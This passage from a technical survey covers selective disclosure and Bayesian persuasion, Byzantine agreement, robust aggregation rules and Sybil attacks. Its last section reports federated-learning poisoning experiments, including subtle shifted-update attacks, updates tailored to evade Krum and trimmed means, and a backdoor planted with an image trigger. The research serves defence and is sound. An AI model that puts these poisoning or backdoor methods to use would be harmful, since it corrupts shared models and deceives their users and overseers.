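The argument works only if buyers know what information the seller has. In Milgrom's model, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that one apple seller in ten hasn't counted the apples and can't prove it. A missing label could then have an innocent explanation. In equilibrium, buyers pay for about 24 apples when a box has no label, and every seller who has counted fewer than 24 says nothing. About 10% of all sellers are silent because they don't know, and about 22% because they are hiding a low number. The sellers who don't know are underpaid, because their boxes hold 50 apples on average.

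Disclosure must also take little money or effort. If labelling a box costs as much as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 apples don't label their boxes, and buyers pay for 10 apples when there is no label. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to take a patient through years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that claim is too vague to check.

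Lastly, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. If they keep assuming that an unlabelled box holds the average of 50 apples, sellers with fewer than 50 stay silent, and buyers pay for 50 apples but receive 25 on average.

Where checking quality is impractical, a warranty can sometimes replace disclosure. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see when it breaks down. Grossman shows that if buyers dislike risk and the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality, they will conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. The second assumption is quite strong, because breakdowns usually also depend on how the owner drives.

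### Ten tests with room for three

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* results. In one equilibrium, the seller always shows the *k* best results and the buyer assumes that no hidden result is better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a seller has ten test results but can show only three. A good product passes each test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5, and the seller shows three passes. A buyer who treats these three as the only tests calculates a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.5)³ ≈ 5.8 to 1 in favour of the product being good. If good and bad products are equally common, the buyer becomes 85% sure that this one is good.

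A buyer who knows that the seller picked the three from ten has to consider how often each kind of product passes at least three tests out of ten. A good product almost always does, and a bad one does with probability 1 − 56/1024 ≈ 0.945. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06 to 1, so the buyer should be only 51% sure that the product is good.

| Tests the seller ran | Good product has three passes to show | Bad product has three passes to show | Ratio in favour of "good" |
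|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% | 5.83 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 31.3% | 3.03 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 50.0% | 1.98 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 94.5% | 1.06 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.98% | 1.00 |

The three results shown are the same in every row, so the buyer can't work out the right ratio by examining them more closely. Even one extra test that the buyer doesn't know about cuts the ratio nearly in half.

Input validation that stops false claims moves the supplier from the cheap-talk model to the disclosure model. This helps, because a seller with only two passes can no longer show three, but the supplier can still choose which true results to show. The receiver can correct for that selection only if it knows how the supplier made it. It might get the number of tests from the laboratory that ran them. It could also choose at random which three results to see, in which case three passes favour "good" by the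 full 5.8 to 1. Seeing all ten would be better still. Nine passes and one failure favour "good" by about 40 to 1, while five of each favour "bad" by about 165 to 1.

### Choosing what to measure

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a supplier who can neither lie nor hide results but publicly chooses which tests to run. The receiver is Bayesian, meaning it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability.

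In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The judge knows that a defendant in this group is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and in the model she convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the investigation was designed to produce convictions.

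The judge convicts 60 defendants, 30 of them wrongly, and acquits 40, all correctly, so she is right in 70% of cases. She would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

This kind of persuasion is limited because a Bayesian receiver's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to its prior belief. In the example, the receiver's belief in guilt is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases, because the average would then exceed 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the supplier gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs, including games with cheap talk or selective disclosure. A rational receiver who understands the game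 therefore has some protection against every supplier.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the requirement to report every outcome can be relaxed. Their results are the same if the supplier sees the outcome privately and may conceal it, as long as the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the supplier reports. Unravelling then leads the prosecutor to report the outcome, because the judge treats a missing report as bad news for the prosecution. Their real-world example is medical research, where the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Such a register provides the number that the buyer in the ten-tests example lacks, but it doesn't stop a company from registering a trial whose design favours its drug.

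### A propagandist who shares real studies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model what happens when receivers don't correct for selection. They base the model on the US tobacco industry, whose research committee in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted research favorable to the industry and questioned the rest.

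In the model, scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who currently favour B try it a fixed number of times, then all the scientists use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and their neighbours'. Policy makers run no tests. They start out doubting B and update their beliefs on the results of the scientists they listen to. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants the policy makers to prefer A.

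Under the first strategy, selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only the real results that happen to favour A. Weatherall and colleagues simulated communities of 4 to 50 scientists, running each setting 1,000 times. In many settings the scientists correctly concluded that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

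A calculation from the model's rules shows why. Suppose that B succeeds 55% of the time, that the alternative hypothesis is 45%, and that all scientists are testing B in studies of 10 trials. About 26% of the studies then have more failures than successes. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of a study is proportional to its successes minus its failures, which is +1 on average. The propagandist passes on only the studies with more failures than successes, which adds an average of −0.79 for every study the community runs. A policy maker who also listens directly to a share *s* of the scientists receives a net *s* − 0.79 per study, so its beliefs move toward the wrong hypothesis on average unless *s* is above 79%. With 100 trials per study, the threshold is only about 8%, because few studies that large have more failures than successes, and those that do usually have them by a small margin.

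Under the second strategy, biased production, the propagandist pays for additional studies and publishes only those that favour A. This also misleads policy makers, but often less effectively than selective sharing. Weatherall and colleagues add that journalists who try to be "fair" to both sides can unintentionally have a similar effect. They also argue that outright fraud is unnecessary, and that it is riskier and often less effective than these methods. Their evidence for the claim about effectiveness is weaker, because neither strategy they model includes fabricated results.

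The model makes some generous assumptions, several of which Weatherall and colleagues point out. A policy maker who receives the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice, which exaggerates the effect but doesn't create it. In the calculation above, a policy maker who recognised the repeats would still need to listen to about 44% of the scientists when studies have 10 trials. The reported averages also leave out runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer.

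Philosophers often object that such simplified models show only how something could happen. Weatherall and colleagues reply that historians have already documented the tobacco industry's methods, and that the model adds a way to ask what would have happened without them. They don't claim that propaganda was the only cause of slow tobacco policy.

A more serious objection is that the policy makers treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Weatherall and colleagues nevertheless describe these policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. Milgrom's buyer would ask why the propagandist never passes on a study that favours B. The simulations therefore show how much selection harms receivers who ignore it, but not how many real policy makers ignore it.

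### Agents that don't reason this way

Equilibrium analysis can't show whether agents understand how the information they receive was generated and respond to it rationally, because it assumes that they do. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) explains that the theory of Bayesian persuasion deals with decision makers who do both. The protection it predicts therefore applies only to such decision makers.

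The ten-tests example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, as in the judge example, that 30% of products are good and a buyer purchases only if a product is at least 50% likely to be good. No seller can persuade a rational buyer who understands the game to purchase more than 60% of the time. A naive buyer who takes three passes at face value raises its estimate from 30% to 71% and purchases. Sellers can show three passes for about 96% of products, so the naive buyer purchases about 96% of the time, and fewer than a third of its purchases are good. A buyer who knows about the ten tests estimates 31% from the same three passes, so it never purchases.

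Small departures from the assumptions can also hurt the supplier. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly at the point where she is willing to convict, so if she secretly requires 51% certainty, the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. Robertson finds that persuasion fails if the prosecutor underestimates the judge's loss aversion, which is how much more heavily she weighs losses than equal gains. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, analyses the case where the two sides start from different beliefs.

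An equilibrium also doesn't explain how agents come to behave as it describes. A buyer could learn to distrust unlabelled boxes by opening enough of them, without reasoning about sellers, but this would take feedback that many receivers never get. For example, a policy maker who chooses A may never find out how well B would have worked. We have to test a particular person, trading program or language model to find out whether they take into account that the true claims they see were selected.

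## Proofs about agreement and robust aggregation in groups

Protections from game theory require receivers to know what their suppliers want. Computer scientists have studied a protection that does not require this but relies on honest agents outnumbering dishonest ones. Their proofs concern groups in which most agents follow an agreed procedure and a limited number are Byzantine. In this section, *n* is the number of agents, *f* is the number of Byzantine agents, and the corruption fraction *f*/*n* is a share of agents, not of inputs.

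### The Byzantine generals

The term "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of a Byzantine army surround an enemy city. Their generals communicate only by messenger and must all follow the same plan, but some of them may be traitors. Before they can vote on a plan, they need a reliable way for one general to send a value to the others. Lamport and colleagues therefore study a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, with two conditions:

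1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. By condition 2, the first lieutenant must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully tells the first that its order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so it attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys its own order and retreats, which violates condition 1.

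In general, *n* generals can cope with *f* traitors among them only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. To prove this, suppose that some procedure let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then use the procedure by each simulating *f* of the 3*f* generals. One traitor among the three would control only *f* simulated generals, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same limit applies to generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

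With four generals, the loyal ones can agree despite one traitor. After receiving the order, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, then obeys the majority of its three values, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three values and so make the same choice. This takes nine messages. For more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay the relayed messages, and the total rises to 156 for seven generals and 3,609 for ten.

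The limit disappears if the generals' messages carry signatures that nobody can forge and anyone can check. When a traitorous commander sends contradictory orders, the lieutenants show each other the signed copies. Only the commander could have signed both, so the lieutenants know who the traitor is and apply a rule they fixed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors.

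Signatures don't stop a traitor from withholding a message. The procedures above work only if the receiver can tell that a message is missing, for instance because a deadline has passed. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the receiver can't tell a silent agent from a slow one. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (2026) restates the classic result that, in this setting, no deterministic procedure can guarantee exact agreement if even one agent may crash.

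### Agreement on a value and the truth of that value

Neither condition requires the commander's message to be true. Lamport and colleagues point this out when they apply their results to computers that read a shared sensor. If a radar is faulty, a solution to the generals problem guarantees only that all the computers use the same reading, which may be meaningless.

A supplier who sends everyone the same signed false report, or the same selection of true reports, therefore passes the test. The procedures stop suppliers from telling different receivers different things, which matters when the receivers must act together. To get closer to the truth, the receivers need several suppliers who observed the same thing separately, and a robust way to combine their reports. For missile defence, Lamport and colleagues recommend several radars as well as several computers.

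### Agents that hear only their neighbours

In a large network of sensors or robots, an agent may not know who all the others are. A simple way to reach a common value is for each agent to average its own value with those of its neighbours, again and again, but one agent that never changes its value can then drag all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a more careful rule called W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). Each honest agent repeats three steps:

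1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It discards the *F* highest of the values above its own and the *F* lowest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than *F* on one side, it discards all of those.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it kept.

Each agent allows for *F* bad neighbours. Under the F-local condition, no honest agent has more than *F* bad neighbours. This is more permissive than a limit of *F* bad agents in the whole network, because a large network can contain many bad agents if they are spread out. The rule succeeds if the honest agents' values converge and never leave the range of their starting values.

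Take five agents who can all hear each other, with *F* = 1 and equal weights. Four are honest and start at 8, 10, 12 and 14. The fifth is Byzantine and always reports 0 to the two lower agents and 100 to the two higher ones. The agent at 8 receives 10, 12, 14 and 0. It discards 14 and 0, then averages 8, 10 and 12 to get 10. The others do the same:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
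|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 11.33 | 11.33 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks from 6 to 2 to 0.67, and all four agents approach 11, which happens to be the honest average. The fifth agent can shift the result more with a subtler lie. If it reports 14 to everyone in every round, the honest agents converge to about 12.2. That is still within their starting range, so the guarantee holds, but it is about 1.2 above the honest average.

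The rule can fail even when no agent lies. Suppose six agents form two groups of three. Each agent receives values from the other two in its group and from one agent in the other group. The first group starts at 10 and the second at 20. With *F* = 1, every agent in the first group receives 10, 10 and 20, discards the 20 and stays at 10. The second group likewise stays at 20, so the two groups never agree.

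This network is well connected in the usual sense, because cutting it in two requires removing three agents. But no single agent hears from enough of the other group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses a stricter property, *r*-robustness, that captures this. A set of agents is *r*-reachable if at least one of its members has *r* or more neighbours outside the set. A network is *r*-robust if, for every two non-empty sets of agents with no member in common, at least one is *r*-reachable. In the six-agent network, each agent has only one neighbour outside its group, so the network is only 1-robust.

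W-MSR succeeds under the F-local condition if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. Whenever two groups in such a network hold different values, some agent in one of them has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. That agent discards at most 2*F* values, so it uses at least one from outside. A network of *n* agents in which everyone hears everyone is as robust as possible, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives its robustness as *n*/2, rounded up. The five-agent network above is therefore 3-robust, which is just enough for *F* = 1. This guarantee needs at least 4*F* + 1 agents, compared with 3*f* + 1 in the generals problem. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that a weaker condition is enough if the whole network has at most *F* bad agents and each sends all its neighbours the same value.

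Designers can't easily check a large network for robustness. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network. They also find that several common kinds of random network are about as robust as they are connected. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that networks need fewer links if agents also relay values from their neighbours' neighbours. For networks that are still too sparse, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) gives an algorithm and conditions under which some of the agents can agree.

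The failure of the six agents also shows a drawback of robust rules. Each agent receives true, new information from one neighbour and discards it because a single unusual report looks like a lie.

### Why averaging model updates fails

Agents that train a model together usually send lists of numbers rather than single values. In a common arrangement, a server sends the current model to all the agents. Each agent uses its own data to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

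Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one Byzantine agent can make this average equal any value it chooses. Suppose four honest agents send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for one parameter, which add up to 0.8. The fifth agent can make the average of all five −1 by sending −5.8, because (0.8 − 5.8)/5 = −1. It can do the same for every other parameter. Unequal weights don't help, because the Byzantine agent can scale its report to compensate unless the server gives it a weight of zero, and the server would have to know which agent is Byzantine to do that. The Byzantine agent needs to know the other reports to hit an exact target, but it can ruin the model without them by sending huge numbers.

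### Four robust rules

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest. Both are simple, but they can produce combinations that no agent would want. Suppose three honest agents propose how to divide a budget among three projects, and each proposes giving everything to a different one. The proposed shares for each project are 1, 0 and 0, so the median gives nothing to any project.

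The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. When each report is a single number, this is the ordinary median. When reports contain several numbers, the server has to approximate it iteratively.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks the report with the lowest total squared distance to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other reports. The restriction to near neighbours is important because two bad agents can together defeat a simpler rule that counts the distances to all the other reports. If the honest reports are 9, 10, 10 and 11, one bad agent can report 1000 and the other 208. The average of all six reports is then 208, and the average of a set of numbers has the lowest total squared distance to them, so the simpler rule picks 208.

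One way to compare these rules is a coefficient κ, which limits the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average:

squared error ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest reports from their own average).

The inequality must hold whatever the bad agents send. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists proven κ values of 6(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*) for a variant of Krum, 4(*n* − *f*)²/(*n* − 2*f*)² for the geometric median, and 6*f*(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*)² for the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median has the same value as the geometric median, because the two are identical for a single parameter and the squared errors add up across parameters. No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 0.125 when 10 of 100 agents are bad.

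| Rule | Bad agents it allows | Work for *n* reports of *d* numbers | Proven κ, 10 bad in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | fewer than *n*/2 | sort *n* values, *d* times | 5.06 |
| Trimmed mean | fewer than *n*/2 | sort *n* values, *d* times | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | fewer than *n*/2 | repeated passes over all *nd* numbers | 5.06 |
| Krum | fewer than (*n* − 2)/2 | of the order of *n*²(*d* + log *n*) | 6.75 |

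For 100 updates of a million numbers each, Krum has to calculate the distance between every pair of updates, which makes 4,950 distances. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in the table mainly because it still averages most of the reports. If it is set to allow for no bad agents, it becomes the ordinary mean. The κ coefficients are only proven upper limits, so a rule with a higher κ does not necessarily perform worse in practice.

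### How far the result can stray

When each agent reports a single number, the median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the agents are bad. When each agent reports several numbers, the equivalent guarantee is that the result lies in the convex hull of the honest reports (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), and this can be impossible even if fewer than half the agents are bad. Suppose three agents report the corners of a triangle and any one of them may be lying. The server doesn't know which one, so to guarantee that the result lies between the two honest reports, it would have to choose a point on all three edges, and no such point exists.

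The same argument with more corners shows that when each report contains *k* numbers, no rule can guarantee this once 1/(*k* + 1) of the agents are bad. *DeFSM* (2026), which combines updates in a two-dimensional plane, can therefore tolerate up to a third. With a thousand numbers per report, the limit is below 0.1%.

*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) avoids this by requiring only that the result stay close to the smallest ball that contains the honest reports, so the number of bad agents it can tolerate need not fall as reports get longer. The geometric median meets a similar requirement. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves that the median can leave the convex hull of the honest reports, but its distance from them is limited. If a share α of the agents is bad and the honest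 reports all lie in a ball of radius *r*, the geometric median is at most *r*(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) from the ball's centre. This bound is 1.006*r* when a tenth of the agents are bad and 1.34*r* when 40% are bad, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining scores from several language models, gives an arrangement of reports that reaches the bound exactly.

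But a radius is useful only if it is small. If the honest reports are far apart, the ball must be large, and the liars can move the result a long way inside it.

### Two cases worked by hand

In the first case, four honest agents report 9, 10, 10 and 11, and a bad one reports 1000. In the second, five honest agents report 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and two bad ones both report 12. The rules that need *f* use its correct value.

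| Rule | 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and two lies of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 208 | 10.57 |
| Median | 10 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.33 | 11 |
| Krum | 10 | 12 |

All the robust rules handle the first case well, but in the second they all do worse than the plain mean. The sorted reports are 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 12, so the median is 11. The liars would get the same median by reporting a million, but a check for implausible values would catch that, while it would miss a false 12 because an honest agent also reported 12. Krum does worst because it selects for reports that are close together, and the two lies and the honest 12 form the tightest cluster.

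The rules still meet their guarantees in the second case, because the error is small compared with the distances between honest reports that κ allows for. So robust aggregation limits the damage to roughly how much honest agents already disagree. It doesn't identify the liars, and it may use their reports. Researchers have built attacks on this principle, and their measured effects are covered with the training experiments.

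Like the proofs about a single learner, these guarantees assume that the number of bad agents has a known limit, that honest agents' reports resemble one another, and that honest agents make errors independently.

### When one party has many identities

Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and the other proofs need this too. Sybil identities break this assumption. In the second case above, suppose each of the two liars opens three accounts. They now send six of the eleven reports, so they can set the median to any value they choose. The server has followed the rule correctly, but the corruption fraction has risen from 2/7 to 6/11. Signatures don't prevent this, because each account can have its own valid signature.

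One possible defence is to remove duplicate reports before combining the rest, as *DeFSM* does. In the second case this leaves 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the median returns to 10. But the liars could report 11.98 and 11.99, bringing the median back to 11. Removing duplicates can also discard good evidence when honest agents agree exactly, as they often do if the answers are "yes" or "no". A limit on bad agents therefore has to come from outside the aggregation rule, for instance from an authority that checks identities. Douceur argued that such an authority is hard to replace.

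Even when identities are secure, the server has to guess how many agents are bad. If it guesses too low, bad reports get through. For example, a trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end of 9, 10, 10, 11, 1000 and 1000 keeps one of the false values and gives about 258. If it guesses too high, it discards honest information. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that, on some learning problems, an error proportional to *f*′/(*n* − *f* − *f*′) is unavoidable, where *f*′ is the server's guess and is at least *f*, the actual number of bad agents among *n*. This error occurs even if the bad agents behave perfectly. With 100 agents, 10 of them bad, the factor is 0.125 for a correct guess and 0.5 for a guess of 30.

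### When honest agents differ

Suppose 100 agents each measure the temperature in their own town, at most ten of them lie, and a server must estimate the average over the honest ones. Ninety agents report 20 degrees and ten report 29. If the ten reporting 29 are lying, the honest average is 20. But those ten may be honest agents in warm towns, while ten of the other agents are lying. The honest average is then (80 × 20 + 10 × 29)/90 = 21 degrees. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least half a degree in one of them, however accurate the thermometers are.

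This example also shows where the lower limit on κ comes from. If the ten warm reports are lies, the honest agents agree perfectly, so the server must answer exactly 20 to satisfy the inequality. If the warm reports are honest and ten of the others are lies, that answer has a squared error of 1, while the honest reports have an average squared distance of 8 from their average. So κ must be at least 1/8, which is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). This caution also causes an error when all 100 agents are honest, because the server still answers 20 although their average is 20.9.

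Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extend the argument to training. Each agent's loss measures how badly the model does on that agent's data, and the server wants to minimise the average loss of the honest agents. Two numbers, *G* and *B*, describe how much the honest agents differ. For every setting of the model,

average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ *G*² + *B*² × (squared length of the mean gradient).

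*G* covers differences that remain even at the best model, as with the towns. *B* covers differences that grow with the distance from the best model, which happens when some agents' data bear on a question much more than others' do. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless *f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²). Below that point, every algorithm has an excess loss, in the worst case, of at least

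(1/8μ) × *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*²,

where μ measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. In the temperature example, with half the squared error as the loss, μ is 1, *B* is 0 and *G*² is 8. The formula gives 0.125, which is exactly the loss from being wrong by half a degree.

The breakdown point of one half therefore applies only when *B* is 0. It falls to a third at *B*² = 1 and a tenth at *B*² = 8. For example, suppose 100 cars are learning how to brake on ice. Ten honest cars have driven on ice, 80 honest cars have driven only on dry roads, and ten cars send false gradients. The data from dry roads don't favour any setting for ice, so those 80 cars send a gradient of zero for it. For the 90 honest cars, *B*² is 8, and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly ten cars in 100. At that point, as many cars are sending false gradients as there are honest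 cars that have driven on ice, so the server can't tell which ten to trust, even though 90 of the 100 cars are honest.

The size of *B* depends on the task. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case upper bound of 2(*L*/μ − 1) on *B*² for a common class of problems, where *L* is the sharpest curvature of any honest agent's loss. If *L* is ten times μ, the bound on *B*² is 18, and a server that has no other information about the agents is guaranteed to tolerate only about 5% bad agents.

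Honest reports also differ because each agent usually calculates its gradient from a small random part of its data. A liar can hide within this noise while pushing in the same direction every round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains that a robust rule alone is not enough against such attacks and that the training algorithm has to change too. One remedy is momentum, in which each agent sends a running average of its recent gradients. Suppose honest reports are typically wrong by 1 in a random direction and a liar's reports are always wrong by +1. The liar looks ordinary in a single round, but when reports are averaged over 100 rounds, honest errors shrink to about 0.1 while the liar's error is still 1, so it stands out.

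Momentum can't remove real differences between agents, because a warm town is still warm after 100 rounds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, make this precise for any rule with a known κ. Without momentum, the squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at the best model, levels off at a value of the order of

κ(*G*² + σ²)/(1 − κ*B*²),

where σ² measures the random noise. Momentum removes the σ² term. The *G*² term remains, and they prove that neither term can be smaller in general for the algorithm in question. With the lowest possible κ, the *G*² term has the same form as the bound of Allouah and colleagues.

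These matching limits are the most complete results on the subject so far. To prove that the error is unavoidable, Ruan and colleagues construct an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ permits in every round. This shows that a value of κ alone can't guarantee a smaller error, but a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better on ordinary data. The 2023 bound is stronger in this respect because it applies to every algorithm. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) similarly finds that a newer training method has an error from differences between honest participants that adjusting the method's settings can't remove, but the paper does not prove that its bound is the best possible.

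A server with a small trusted dataset, like the one Konstantinov and Lampert used, can avoid these limits. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that need such a dataset, arguing that servers often don't have one.

### When honest errors have a common source

The assumption of independent errors is easy to miss because it can fail even when there are no bad agents. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from the same distribution, and Ruan and colleagues assume that the noise in different agents' gradients is independent.

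Shared errors don't cancel out the way independent errors do. If a factory calibrates 100 thermometers 1 degree too high, the mean and median of their readings will both be about 1 degree too high, and no rule that only compares the readings with each other can detect the error.

A shared source can also give one outsider control over many honest agents. Suppose five agents report a temperature that is really about 10 degrees. Two use their own thermometers and report 10 and 11. The other three copy a reading of 50 that someone posted on a website, so the median is 50. All five agents followed the procedure and reported what they found, so counting dishonest agents gives *f* = 0. But the proofs apply only if the server counts the three copied reports as bad.

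The server would get a better answer if it gave the website a single vote. The values would then be 10, 11 and 50, with a median of 11. To do this, the server needs to know where each report came from, which is information the rules in this section don't use.

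## Experiments on training with data and updates from others

The proofs about groups bound the damage bad agents can do, but usually only in the worst case or up to an unknown constant. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that such an error bound looks the same whether the constant is 1 or 100, although the constant can determine whether the trained model is usable. In training experiments, researchers measure the damage directly by training a model with some bad suppliers and again without them, then comparing how well the two versions do on new examples.

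Most of these experiments use federated learning, in which many agents, called clients or workers, train one model together without handing over their data. As in the proofs, a server sends the clients the current model in each round and combines the updates they return. An update is the change a client would make to the model after training on its own data.

Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

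An attacker can corrupt a client's update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds false examples to the client's data, and the client's software calculates the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and sends any update it chooses. Until the last part of this section, the corruption fraction is the share of clients that the attacker controls.

Researchers nearly always simulate the clients in these experiments by dividing a public dataset into parts and treating each part as one client's data. The usual datasets are MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

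### Lies that fit in with the honest updates

Early robust rules were designed to resist updates far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested updates that are only slightly wrong. The attackers didn't see the honest workers' data. They used their own data to estimate the average and spread of honest updates. They then all sent the same update, shifted from that average by 1 or 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter.

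A calculation for a single parameter shows why this works. Suppose that honest updates follow a normal distribution and 24% of the workers send a value 1.5 standard deviations above the honest average. The mean of all updates moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations. The median moves by 0.41, because 0.5/0.76 = 65.8% of the honest updates lie below that point. Krum selects a single update, so its result moves by the full 1.5 if that update is false. The shift is small in any one round, but it has the same direction every time, while honest errors mostly cancel out.

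The experiments showed a similar pattern. With 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of 1 standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 66% with Krum and 52% with Bulyan, which combines Krum and a trimmed mean. These are evidently relative drops, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. The model trained with Krum would therefore be right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Baruch and colleagues still don't recommend plain averaging, because an attacker who expects it can skew the average by having one worker send an enormous update.

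They also planted backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, in this case a bright square in the corner of an image. With the trimmed mean, the CIFAR10 model gave the attacker's chosen label to 81% of images with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%, so a server that monitors overall accuracy could easily miss the backdoor.

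Fang and colleagues tailored their attack to the server's rule. The attacker looks for updates that the rule will accept and that push the model as far as possible in the direction opposite to the one it would otherwise take. They simulated 100 workers, 20 of them compromised, and gave the server the exact number of compromised workers. The table shows the error rates of a neural network trained on MNIST.

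| Rule | No attack | Random false updates | Tailored, attacker sees only its own workers | Tailored, attacker sees all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Random false updates did almost no harm, so testing a defence only against them would have overstated how well it works. Krum did worst again, because the false updates are close together, which makes each one look typical. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the attack raised Krum's error to 90%, which is no better than guessing at random among the ten classes.

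### Averaging over time

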